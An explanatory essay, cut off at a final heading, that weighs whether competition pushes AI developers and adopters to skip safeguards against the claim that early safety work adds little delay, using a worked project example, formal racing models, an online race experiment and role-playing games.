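# Competitive pressure, AI safeguards and the time that safety work takes

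## The two claims and what would make them true

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm by giving wrong answers, treating some groups of people worse than others, leaking private information or helping someone commit a crime. A safeguard is any step an organisation takes to prevent such harm. The organisation may test the system, review its ethics or its handling of personal data, limit who can use it, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor it in use, or release it in stages. These steps all take work, and some take time that the organisation would rather spend using or selling the system.

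People disagree about how much it matters that safety work takes time. The pressure claim is that competition forces organisations to skip or shorten safeguards. The small-delay claim is that safeguards add little time to a project if its planners include them from the start.

The two claims tend to be about different organisations. The pressure claim comes mostly from and about frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The small-delay claim comes more often from people who advise adopters, the far larger number of organisations that use AI in their work or products, whether they built or bought it.

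### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The shop, an adopter, rents a language model (a program that reads and writes text) from a frontier developer and connects it to the shop's order records. The plan has four tasks (the figures are invented).

| Task | Hours of work | Weeks from start to finish | What must be ready first |
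|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the model to the order records | 600 | 8 | Nothing |
| Write the help pages that the assistant draws on | 100 | 4 | Nothing |
| Privacy review | 20 | 3 | A description of the data the assistant will use |
| Test the finished assistant | 80 | 2 | Everything above |

Effort is the hours of work a task takes, and elapsed time is how much later the project finishes because of it. The privacy review takes 20 hours of effort, spread over three weeks because the reviewer has other projects. Whether it adds any elapsed time depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the finishing date. Here that chain is eight weeks of connecting and then two of testing, so the shop can launch after ten weeks. If the privacy review starts on the first day, it ends after three weeks. The testers do not need it until the end of week eight, so the review has five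 weeks of slack and could overrun by that much without delaying the launch.

If the team instead remembers the review only after the engineers have finished, the same 20 hours add three weeks. If the reviewer then objects that the assistant keeps a full transcript of every chat, including addresses, the engineers must rebuild part of the connection. Work that a team has to redo because someone found a fault after the part was built is called rework.

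By contrast, nobody can test the finished assistant before it exists, so those two weeks add to the time before launch however early the shop plans them. The testing window is the time testers have with a system before its release or use. Suppose the engineers run a week late, and the managing director has promised the assistant for the November sales because a competitor already has one. The launch date stays the same and the testing window shrinks to a week, although nobody decided to test less.

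### The pressure claim at its strongest

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that rigorous safety procedures slow firms down, that this gives less scrupulous firms an advantage, and that competition then pushes even firms that want to be careful to move faster. The argument is strongest where there is a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain from launching before rivals. Without one, a firm that launches a month late loses a month's sales and perhaps not much else.

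A race to the bottom occurs when rivals lower their safeguards one after another, each because the others might. Suspicion is enough to start one, even if no firm is reckless. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, called the outcome "a really bad equilibrium" in a post that Fortune (2025) reported. He wrote that a laboratory may want to act responsibly, but others can cut corners to catch up, so everyone speeds up.

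Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further and argues that a lone pause is bad for the company and could also leave the world less safe. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, starts from the premise that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one of them paused to put safeguards in place while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said more bluntly in an interview quoted by Firstpost that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

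This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that makes money by not pausing. Anthropic itself writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

Most adopters cannot argue that longer testing would make the world more dangerous. If the furniture shop tests for another week, it may lose customers to a rival with a quicker chatbot, so its version of the pressure claim rests only on lost trade.

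### The small-delay claim at its strongest

Giles Lindsay, vice chair of the Fellowship Committee at BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, writes in an article for the institute that "ethics isn't a delay." Lindsay proposes replacing long forms with short questions that teams can ask during daily work: where the data come from, how the model reaches its decisions, and what happens if it gives the wrong result. Lindsay illustrates the benefit with two organisations that add AI to customer support. One launches quickly, discovers that the model gives lower ratings to queries from older users, and has to withdraw the feature. The other catches a similar fault at a checkpoint and launches smoothly. The comparison explains the idea well but isn't evidence for it, because Lindsay chose both outcomes.

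The strong form of the claim is that safeguards take work, but most of it fits into slack in the schedule and prevents a larger amount of rework later. A US National Academies committee, chaired by the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz, concluded that designing a technology correctly at the outset is much easier than fixing it afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can't Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022) gives the committee's example of third-party cookies, which let data harvesters follow people around the web. John Hennessy, a committee member, thinks that researchers who had considered privacy at the start could have built in more protection before cookies became a universal standard. Once that happens, a fix has to reach everyone who relies on the standard.

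Researchers call the same idea "ethics by design". *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) lists time and cost savings among its long-run benefits. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) contrasts it with retrofitting, where a team adds AI to a process that lacks the necessary data structures and checkpoints.

One reply to the small-delay claim comes from people who favour ethics work. In *From What to How*, Morley and colleagues (2019) reviewed the available tools for putting AI ethics into practice and pointed out that every exercise adds work and cost to research and development. They warned that a full ethical approach might put any single "first mover" at a competitive disadvantage. If they are right, the small-delay claim understates the effort that the pressure claim depends on.

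### How the claims bear on each other

A company in a race has little to gain by skipping a safeguard that takes almost no time. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) explains this through the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a system that is aligned with human values over an equivalent one that is not. In the paper's model, developers who face little or no trade-off between safety and performance keep safety high even when they are closely matched.

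A company can still gain something by skipping safeguards that cause little delay, because delay is only one of their drawbacks. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) at OpenAI, describes three kinds of tax. A performance tax makes the product worse at something, a development tax is the effort and expense, and a time-to-deployment tax is the elapsed time. Leike's example of a performance tax is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious restrictions, some of which got in the way of legitimate uses. Competing generators with fewer restrictions were more widely adopted, although Leike notes that they differed in other ways too. Similarly, if the furniture shop's assistant passes every question about refunds to a human, it may be safe and ready on time, but customers may still hate it.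 Safety work can also take effort away from other projects without causing any delay, as when the privacy reviewer spends 20 hours that could have gone to another project.

So proving the small-delay claim would weaken the pressure claim but not disprove it. Both claims can also be true, of different safeguards. The shop, for example, can fit its privacy review into slack time but not its testing. At a frontier developer, more of the work may be on the critical path. Leike describes alignment training as a series of steps: a team collects prompts and example answers, trains the model on them, collects human comparisons of its outputs, trains it again, and then has people evaluate the result. Each step usually needs debugging and several attempts.

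Some safeguards also depend on unfinished research, which can't be scheduled before a launch the way a privacy review can. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Models of ordinary research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay, whereas in the race to artificial general intelligence people often see safety and capability as substitutes, so that investing in one takes away from the other. Lindsay and Anthropic may disagree less than their slogans suggest, because short prompts in a team's daily work and a halt to the training of a frontier model are very different safeguards.

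### Three questions about pressure

The pressure claim needs a yes, a yes and a no to these questions:

- Do organisations under competition do less to prevent harm?
- Is competition the cause?
- Had they a choice?

Firms under competitive pressure may not do less safety work. Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that safety failures bring public backlash and economic cost, and that a poorly aligned system is a less useful product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci observe in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that competition can even slow firms down, because a firm may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

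Competition may plausibly strengthen the safeguards that customers notice and weaken those that protect other people, but this is my guess rather than a finding.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect safeguards to weaken: many harms from AI fall on third parties, so the companies that could prevent them do not bear the full consequences.

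That reason also makes it harder to tell whether competition is the cause, because it would apply even to a company with no rivals. So would Leike's observation that each day of delay loses money if customers would pay for the system today. Bengio and colleagues think competition makes matters worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. But a monopolist in a hurry could cut the same tests, so the question is whether the organisation would have done more safety work without rivals.

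Choice is the hardest of the three to judge. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single AI company can slow down without regulation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applies the same reasoning to countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying "We can't pause", because China won't. Yet Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", and expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. One company's slowdown might also spread to others. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a race model in which rivals respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too.

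Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, rejects the argument that competition leaves AI companies no choice. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he blames the companies for the race, saying they spent years stalling regulation that would have bound them all. If he is right, a company can be under real pressure today and still share the blame for it.

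Developers also have many choices short of a full stop. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, the company promises "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Three questions about delay

The small-delay claim also depends on how much effort safeguards take, how much elapsed time they add, and whether early work replaces later work.

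The effort that safeguards take depends on what a team counts as a safeguard. Three questions at a morning meeting take minutes, while a full review of a system that decides who gets a loan could occupy several specialists. A low time estimate is good news only if the check finds faults, and a very short check may take little time because it finds few.

Safety work can take a long time even when it requires little effort, as with the shop's 20-hour review that took three weeks. Work that requires many hours can also add no elapsed time. Neither the hours worked nor a reviewer's turnaround time is enough to show whether safeguards cause delay, because that depends on whether the work is on the critical path.

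Whether early work replaces late work matters most for the stronger claim, that early work saves time overall. A reviewer who reads a description of the furniture shop's assistant in week one can see that it will store addresses, but not that the finished assistant will invent a refund policy when a customer gets angry. The shop still needs the late test to find faults like the invented policy, so the early review is additional work.

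Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions. A formal model can show that a race would lead to weaker safeguards under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions fit any real company. Experiments are better at isolating competition as a cause, but they usually involve small stakes and participants who do not run AI companies. The record of frontier developers shows what they dropped and when, but their explanations deserve some suspicion because blaming rivals makes them look better. A case history can prove that a company waited and survived, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Surveys report what people believe holds them back. Project data can show the difference in weeks between early and late review, but teams that plan their reviews early may be better run in other ways. Review times show how long an approval took, but they show how much it delayed the project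 only if someone also recorded what the rest of the team was waiting for.

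## Formal models of racing and safety

A formal model of an AI race describes each firm with a few numbers, such as how much faster it moves without safeguards and how likely it is to fail. The modeller works out what the firms would do if each cared only about its own results. Most of these models concern frontier developers, and most have the firms compete for one large prize, such as being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

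### Two firms and one prize

In a simple example of my own, two equally able firms race for a prize of 100. Each firm either uses safeguards or skips them. Skipping them makes a firm s times as fast, so with s = 1.5 it does three weeks' work in two. But if the winner skipped safeguards, there is a probability p that something goes wrong and neither firm gets the prize. The example leaves out a great deal, including the direct cost of the safeguards.

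If both firms are careful, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 50. Suppose the faster firm always wins. If one firm skips safeguards while its rival is careful, it is certain to win and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is 100 × (1 − p). That is more than 50 whenever p is below 50%. The size of the speed gain makes no difference, because finishing a day early wins as surely as finishing a year early.

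If a lead only improves the odds of winning, and each firm's chance is proportional to its speed, a firm that skips safeguards wins with probability s/(1 + s). It therefore gains by skipping them when p is below (s − 1)/(2s). This threshold is about 16.7% when s = 1.5 and about 2.4% when s = 1.05.

The rival may of course skip safeguards too, which changes the limits.

| What decides the winner | Skipping pays against a careful rival if p is | Skipping pays against a rival that also skips if p is |
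|---|---|---|
| The faster firm always wins, for any s above 1 | below 50% | below 100% |
| Chances proportional to speed, s = 1.5 | below 16.7% | below 20% |
| Chances proportional to speed, s = 1.05 | below 2.4% | below 2.4% |

If the faster firm always wins, a careful firm whose rival skips safeguards gets nothing, so it may as well skip them too. When p is above 50%, two careful firms have no reason to change, but each would skip if it expected the other to. Suspicion alone can therefore start a race, which leaves both firms worse off because each still wins half the time but its expected payoff falls to 50 × (1 − p).

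Shortening the delay a safeguard causes therefore reduces the pressure to skip it only in markets where a small lead does not decide the race. If a redesign cuts the speed gained by skipping the safeguard from 50% to 5%, it removes most of the temptation in those markets but none where a small lead is decisive.

The furniture shop's two weeks of testing fall in between. Without them, it could launch after eight weeks instead of ten, so s = 1.25. If its chance of winning customers were proportional to its speed, skipping the tests would be worthwhile only if the risk of losing everything it had gained was below 10%. I doubt that many customers choose a furniture shop because it had a chatbot first, so the real limit is probably lower.

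### Why careful teams lose

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a longer version of this race. Teams go through W rounds of development, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. In each round they also divide a smaller income, b, from their existing products. A safe team pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at speed s, so it needs only W/s rounds. But a team that always ignores safety has a probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned.

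Han and colleagues model teams that copy higher-earning teams and occasionally try something different, without planning ahead. One type of team is always safe, another never is, and a third starts out safe and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round. The researchers calculate which type spreads, though people playing a race game in an experiment may behave less mechanically.

In a short race the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. Two safe teams share the prize after W rounds, and two unsafe teams share it s times sooner if they avoid a setback. The safe pair earns more per round on average when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads through copying only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 arises because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe team gets half against a safe rival and nothing against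 an unsafe one.

With s = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. If the risk of a setback lies between them, the teams would all earn more if everyone were safe, yet the unsafe ones take over. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Below 33%, the teams do better if everyone rushes, because finishing sooner has value in this model.

The dilemma zone grows as safeguards get quicker. At s = 1.05, the same formulas put its limits at about 5% and 68%, because a team that is 5% faster still takes the whole prize. This is the top row of my table again, and it counts against the hope of ending a winner-takes-all race by making safeguards efficient.

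The results change when the race is so long that income from each round matters more than the final prize. Han and colleagues set c = 1 and b = 4. If nobody catches unsafe teams, the teams earn more by all being safe only when p_r is above 50%. But teams that start safe and then copy their rival have the advantage over unsafe teams once p_r is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the teams are therefore more careful than is best for their earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range. I would not take that advice, because the model defines "social welfare" as the teams' average earnings, which leaves out customers injured by unsafe products.

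Safety is a yes-or-no choice for most of the teams in these models, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. The model also includes the enmity between teams, e, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

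Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows its own ability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the lower safety level makes a disaster more likely. The gain and loss balance when every team's safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1.

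With μ = 2 and e = 1, for example, two teams take full precautions, but five teams lower their safety to 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the five teams disliked each other half as much (e = 0.5), the chance would be 20%.

Enmity, though unusual in an economic model, accounts for a motive that sales figures miss. A developer that thinks its rivals would use powerful AI badly has a reason to race even if it would earn nothing by winning.

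### Rushing, and waiting for someone else to rush

A firm might prefer to let a rival release its product first and see whether anything goes wrong. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it privately during the first period and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period that a firm has the market to itself. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it incurs a liability and can then withdraw the product. If one firm releases a safe product first and the other follows, the first keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

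If private tests catch every fault and releasing an untested product loses money on average, the two firms together would do best to test and wait. I used the formulas to see when they would do so, assuming a 10% chance that a product is unsafe, a liability of ten times the profit, equal weight on both periods, and two products so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

If the first mover keeps more than about 61% of the market, both firms release untested products, whatever each expects the other to do. If it keeps less than about 56%, both wait. Between those shares, each firm prefers to do what it expects the other to do, and Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release, a race driven by the fear of missing out. A firm expects to lose less from releasing early if its rival does too, because each then serves half the market and bears half of the expected loss.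 A lead can be worth racing for even in a market far from winner-takes-all, since a 61% share still leaves the rival with 39%.

Weak private testing can also lead firms to release too late. If their products are similar and private tests miss a lot, a firm can learn more from a rival's launch than from its own tests, while the rival bears any losses. Each firm may then wait for the other, even when they would earn more in total by releasing and finding out what happens. Similarity between products tends to worsen both premature release and excessive delay, which matters because so many AI products are built on the same few underlying models.

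Better testing therefore does not always stop a rush. Good tests make waiting the sensible joint choice for the two firms, but either may still refuse to wait.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI developers. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

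Safety researchers learn more if the race takes longer, so an extra month usually makes the race less dangerous. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in hazard, the accumulated danger of catastrophe, and asks how large the reduction must be before a developer accepts the delay. If one rule binds all three developers, the required reduction is 0.25% for each month of delay, which is the discount rate, or the cost of getting the money later. A developer in a race requires a reduction of about 8.3% a month.

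The formula for the racing developer is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values, the first term is 0.75%, which is three times the discount rate because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The second term, which comes from the contest for the prize, is 7.5%.

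| Who or what sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

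The top row is mostly an input to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing developers would spend half of their computing power on research, and sets κ so that they do. The model can be used to estimate how much slower the same developers would go under one rule if the rest of the scenario is right, but not to show that a real race would take 18 months.

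In the bottom row, only 0.06% of computing power goes to capability research, which is close to stopping it. The developers in the model can accept that because their decisions ignore both income from customers during the period and the public benefits of getting better AI sooner. The limited rule in the second row seems to me a more plausible policy, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

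Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, and a racing developer accepts a month's delay for a 1.7% cut in hazard. The contest for the prize explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the uncounted hazard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the developers race as fast as Gan assumed.

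The result most relevant to safeguards concerns a requirement that every developer use 25% of its computing power for safety research. Racing developers respond by moving all the rest into capability research, leaving none to serve customers. The requirement lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. If the developers also coordinate their speed, the risk falls to 4.1%.

This safeguard takes no time, since the computing power comes from customers, and it lowers the risk by more than 20 percentage points. Most of the danger remains because speed is itself dangerous in this model. If that is also true of real frontier development, the small-delay claim could be right about every individual safeguard and the race would still be unsafe.

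Gan draws the same lesson about the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to voluntary safety audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model each developer gains as much from going faster as before. If the audits made safety research more productive, developers would race harder, which would cancel out roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit. Gan does not model whether the audits would find problems.

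When only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In Gan's model, a lone slowdown therefore makes the world somewhat safer, whereas Anthropic fears it would make the world less safe. But the model assumes that all three developers are equally careful, and Anthropic's fear depends on rivals being less careful.

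### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Gan's model, the risk rises as more developers join. When there are two, they spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and the risk is 53%. The risk is 75% with three developers and 81% with four or five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

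When the number of firms passes a critical level, they all race, even though each expects to lose on average by doing so. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's account of the work that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This result is consistent with executives warning about AI while spending billions on it, although executives who simply expected to get rich would behave in much the same way.

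Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can go toward more safety as well as more speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, players compete through an unsafe activity that destroys them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Most of the danger arises once there are two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. How far the players take the activity depends only on the most reckless one.

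The other models also give mixed results on the effect of adding teams. In Han and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the upper limit of the dilemma zone from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams.

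I trust the finding that rivalry can weaken safeguards much more than any rule about the number of rivals. Rivalry weakens safeguards in every one of these models under some conditions, but the effect of the number of rivals depends on details that nobody has measured.

### Where the assumptions matter most

All of these models contain a trade-off between speed and safety, and most fix it in advance. In my example, an unsafe firm is always faster. But skipping safeguards can also lead to rework. Suppose a firm that skips them finds a fault half the time and loses the race while fixing it. Against a careful rival, it then wins no more often than it would by being careful, so it gains nothing from skipping them even if p is zero. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe work might lengthen the race, but leave this for later research. The small-delay claim depends on this possibility, so the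 models cannot be evidence against that claim.

If a firm has nothing else to lose, the size of the prize doesn't change any of the limits in my example. They are the same for a prize of a billion as for a prize of 100. But suppose each firm also has an existing business worth as much as the prize, which it would lose if its unsafe product failed. Where the faster firm always wins, a firm with a careful rival then gains by skipping safeguards only if p is below 25%, down from 50%. A start-up with one product should therefore face more pressure to skip safeguards than an established company with the same rivals.

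In Gan's results, the risk also rises with the prize's share of what is at stake. If the prize makes up a quarter of the stakes instead of half, racing developers use about 8% of their computing power for capability research and the risk is 49%. If it makes up three quarters, they use 95% and the risk is 81%.

Firms could also agree to make the winner's prize smaller by pledging to share profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a pledge to an earlier race model. In the extended model, firms can gain by joining the pledge even when the race is well under way, and they are often more willing to join when they know more about one another.

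In the example above, p is the chance that the firm loses its prize, which may be much smaller than the chance that somebody gets hurt. If only one harmful failure in ten makes the firm lose its prize, a 20% chance of harm means p is only 2%, and even a 5% gain in speed is worth the risk to the firm.

A company with no rivals can also be too ready to launch. In the model by Choi and colleagues, this happens to a monopolist if its liability is less than D/(1 + C), where D is the total damage and C is the benefit to consumers, both expressed as multiples of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should be liable for half of the damage.

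In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, making teams share the harm from a disaster hardly changes anything. Even if a disaster at an unsafe team also wipes out its safe rival's earnings, the limits of the dilemma zone stay the same, because a safe team that has lost the race has few earnings left to lose.

Information about teams' abilities has the least obvious effect on risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams, and with μ = 2 and e = 1 as before, there is no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own ability, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. A leading team with a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, but only if it knows the rival is close.

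Other models weigh against taking this as an argument for secrecy. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. In Gan's own model, developers that publish all their capability findings at once slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

The difference lies in what the firms reveal. A public ranking shows a developer how close its rivals are and leaves it a reason to compete for the lead, whereas a published method removes the lead by letting rivals catch up. Gan warns that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign competitors can read them too. While a developer withholds a finding, it has a head start again and therefore a reason to race.

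## Experiments and comparisons from other fields

Researchers have observed people's behavior under pressure rather than modeling it. They have put volunteers into small artificial races, run role-playing games about AI companies, and studied other fields with records of how careful people were when they faced competition or a deadline. None of these settings closely resembles a frontier developer, but some let researchers compare similar people under more and less pressure.

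### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested people in a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled in *To regulate or not*. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

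The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round, players also earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

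Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly preregistered their main predictions, which turned out to be wrong. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. They also expected a player's general taste for risk to predict unsafe play. To measure it, they had each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict who would play unsafely.

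After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and its players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for players' backgrounds. The groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. This is therefore weak evidence that risk made people more careful.

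The rules may explain why such a large risk had so little effect. As in the winner-takes-all models, a player with a tiny lead wins as much as one with a large lead. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points (half the prize, plus one point per round). If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins by half a step unless there is a setback. The risk of a setback is only 10% (a ninth of 90%), so the player's expected payoff rises to about 99 points. The rival has the same incentive, but if both players choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect less than 7 points.

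The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they searched it for other patterns. Such findings are less reliable, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will usually find something. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players tended to copy their rivals. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's safe choice would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after a rival's unsafe one.

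The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that regression, the copying effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Pairs may have settled into a careful or reckless pattern early on, after which the latest move mattered less. But the computer matched players at random, so reckless people did not seek each other out, and some influence between rivals is still the most likely explanation.

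The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make an unsafe choice again. The researchers cite earlier contest experiments that offer some support, in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the reward.

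A more basic limit for testing the pressure claim is that the experiment had no group without competition. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to chase. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, but an unsafe move also paid more in every round, so the experiment can't show how much of their unsafe play was due to the race.

The stakes were small too. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of at most £5. A player who suffered a setback lost only a couple of pounds that they hadn't had before the experiment, and nobody else was hurt. A company has shareholders, regulators and a reputation, and its failures can injure people who never agreed to the risk. Larger stakes might make its managers more careful than these players, or a larger prize might make them less careful. The experiment is evidence that people often respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking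 risks themselves, which a race to the bottom requires, but it provides no estimate of how often companies do so.

### AI companies around a table

Role-playing games come closer to the decisions that AI companies face, but they are much less controlled. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. They compete to develop AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team chooses its policies and divides its research effort between projects, including safety work. A facilitator then decides what happens, and a dice roll usually helps determine whether the finished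 AI is safe.

The company teams often stressed safety when they talked to governments and neglected it in their own research. Some ignored it until the last moment, then hurried to fill the gaps or tried to get governments to pay for the work. Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone.

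Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games. After an agreement, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and at least one usually defected. When teams made all their research public, the companies nearly always raced anyway, which gives some reason to doubt Gan's finding that developers would slow down if they published all their capability results at once.

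The people who ran the game greatly influenced these outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so that companies "will race ahead" unless governments act. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged the players' moves, decided how safe an advanced system was and wrote the paper with one other researcher. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and mostly report that things happened "often" or "usually" without giving counts. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

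The players were unusual as well. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI risk and some work on it. The fact that even these players put off safety work could suggest that the incentives are strong, but they may also have been acting out how they thought a reckless company would behave, as is natural in a role-playing game. The games are useful for finding ways in which a race could go wrong, such as a secret breach of a treaty, but they can't show how likely any of them is.

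### Scientists who race to publish

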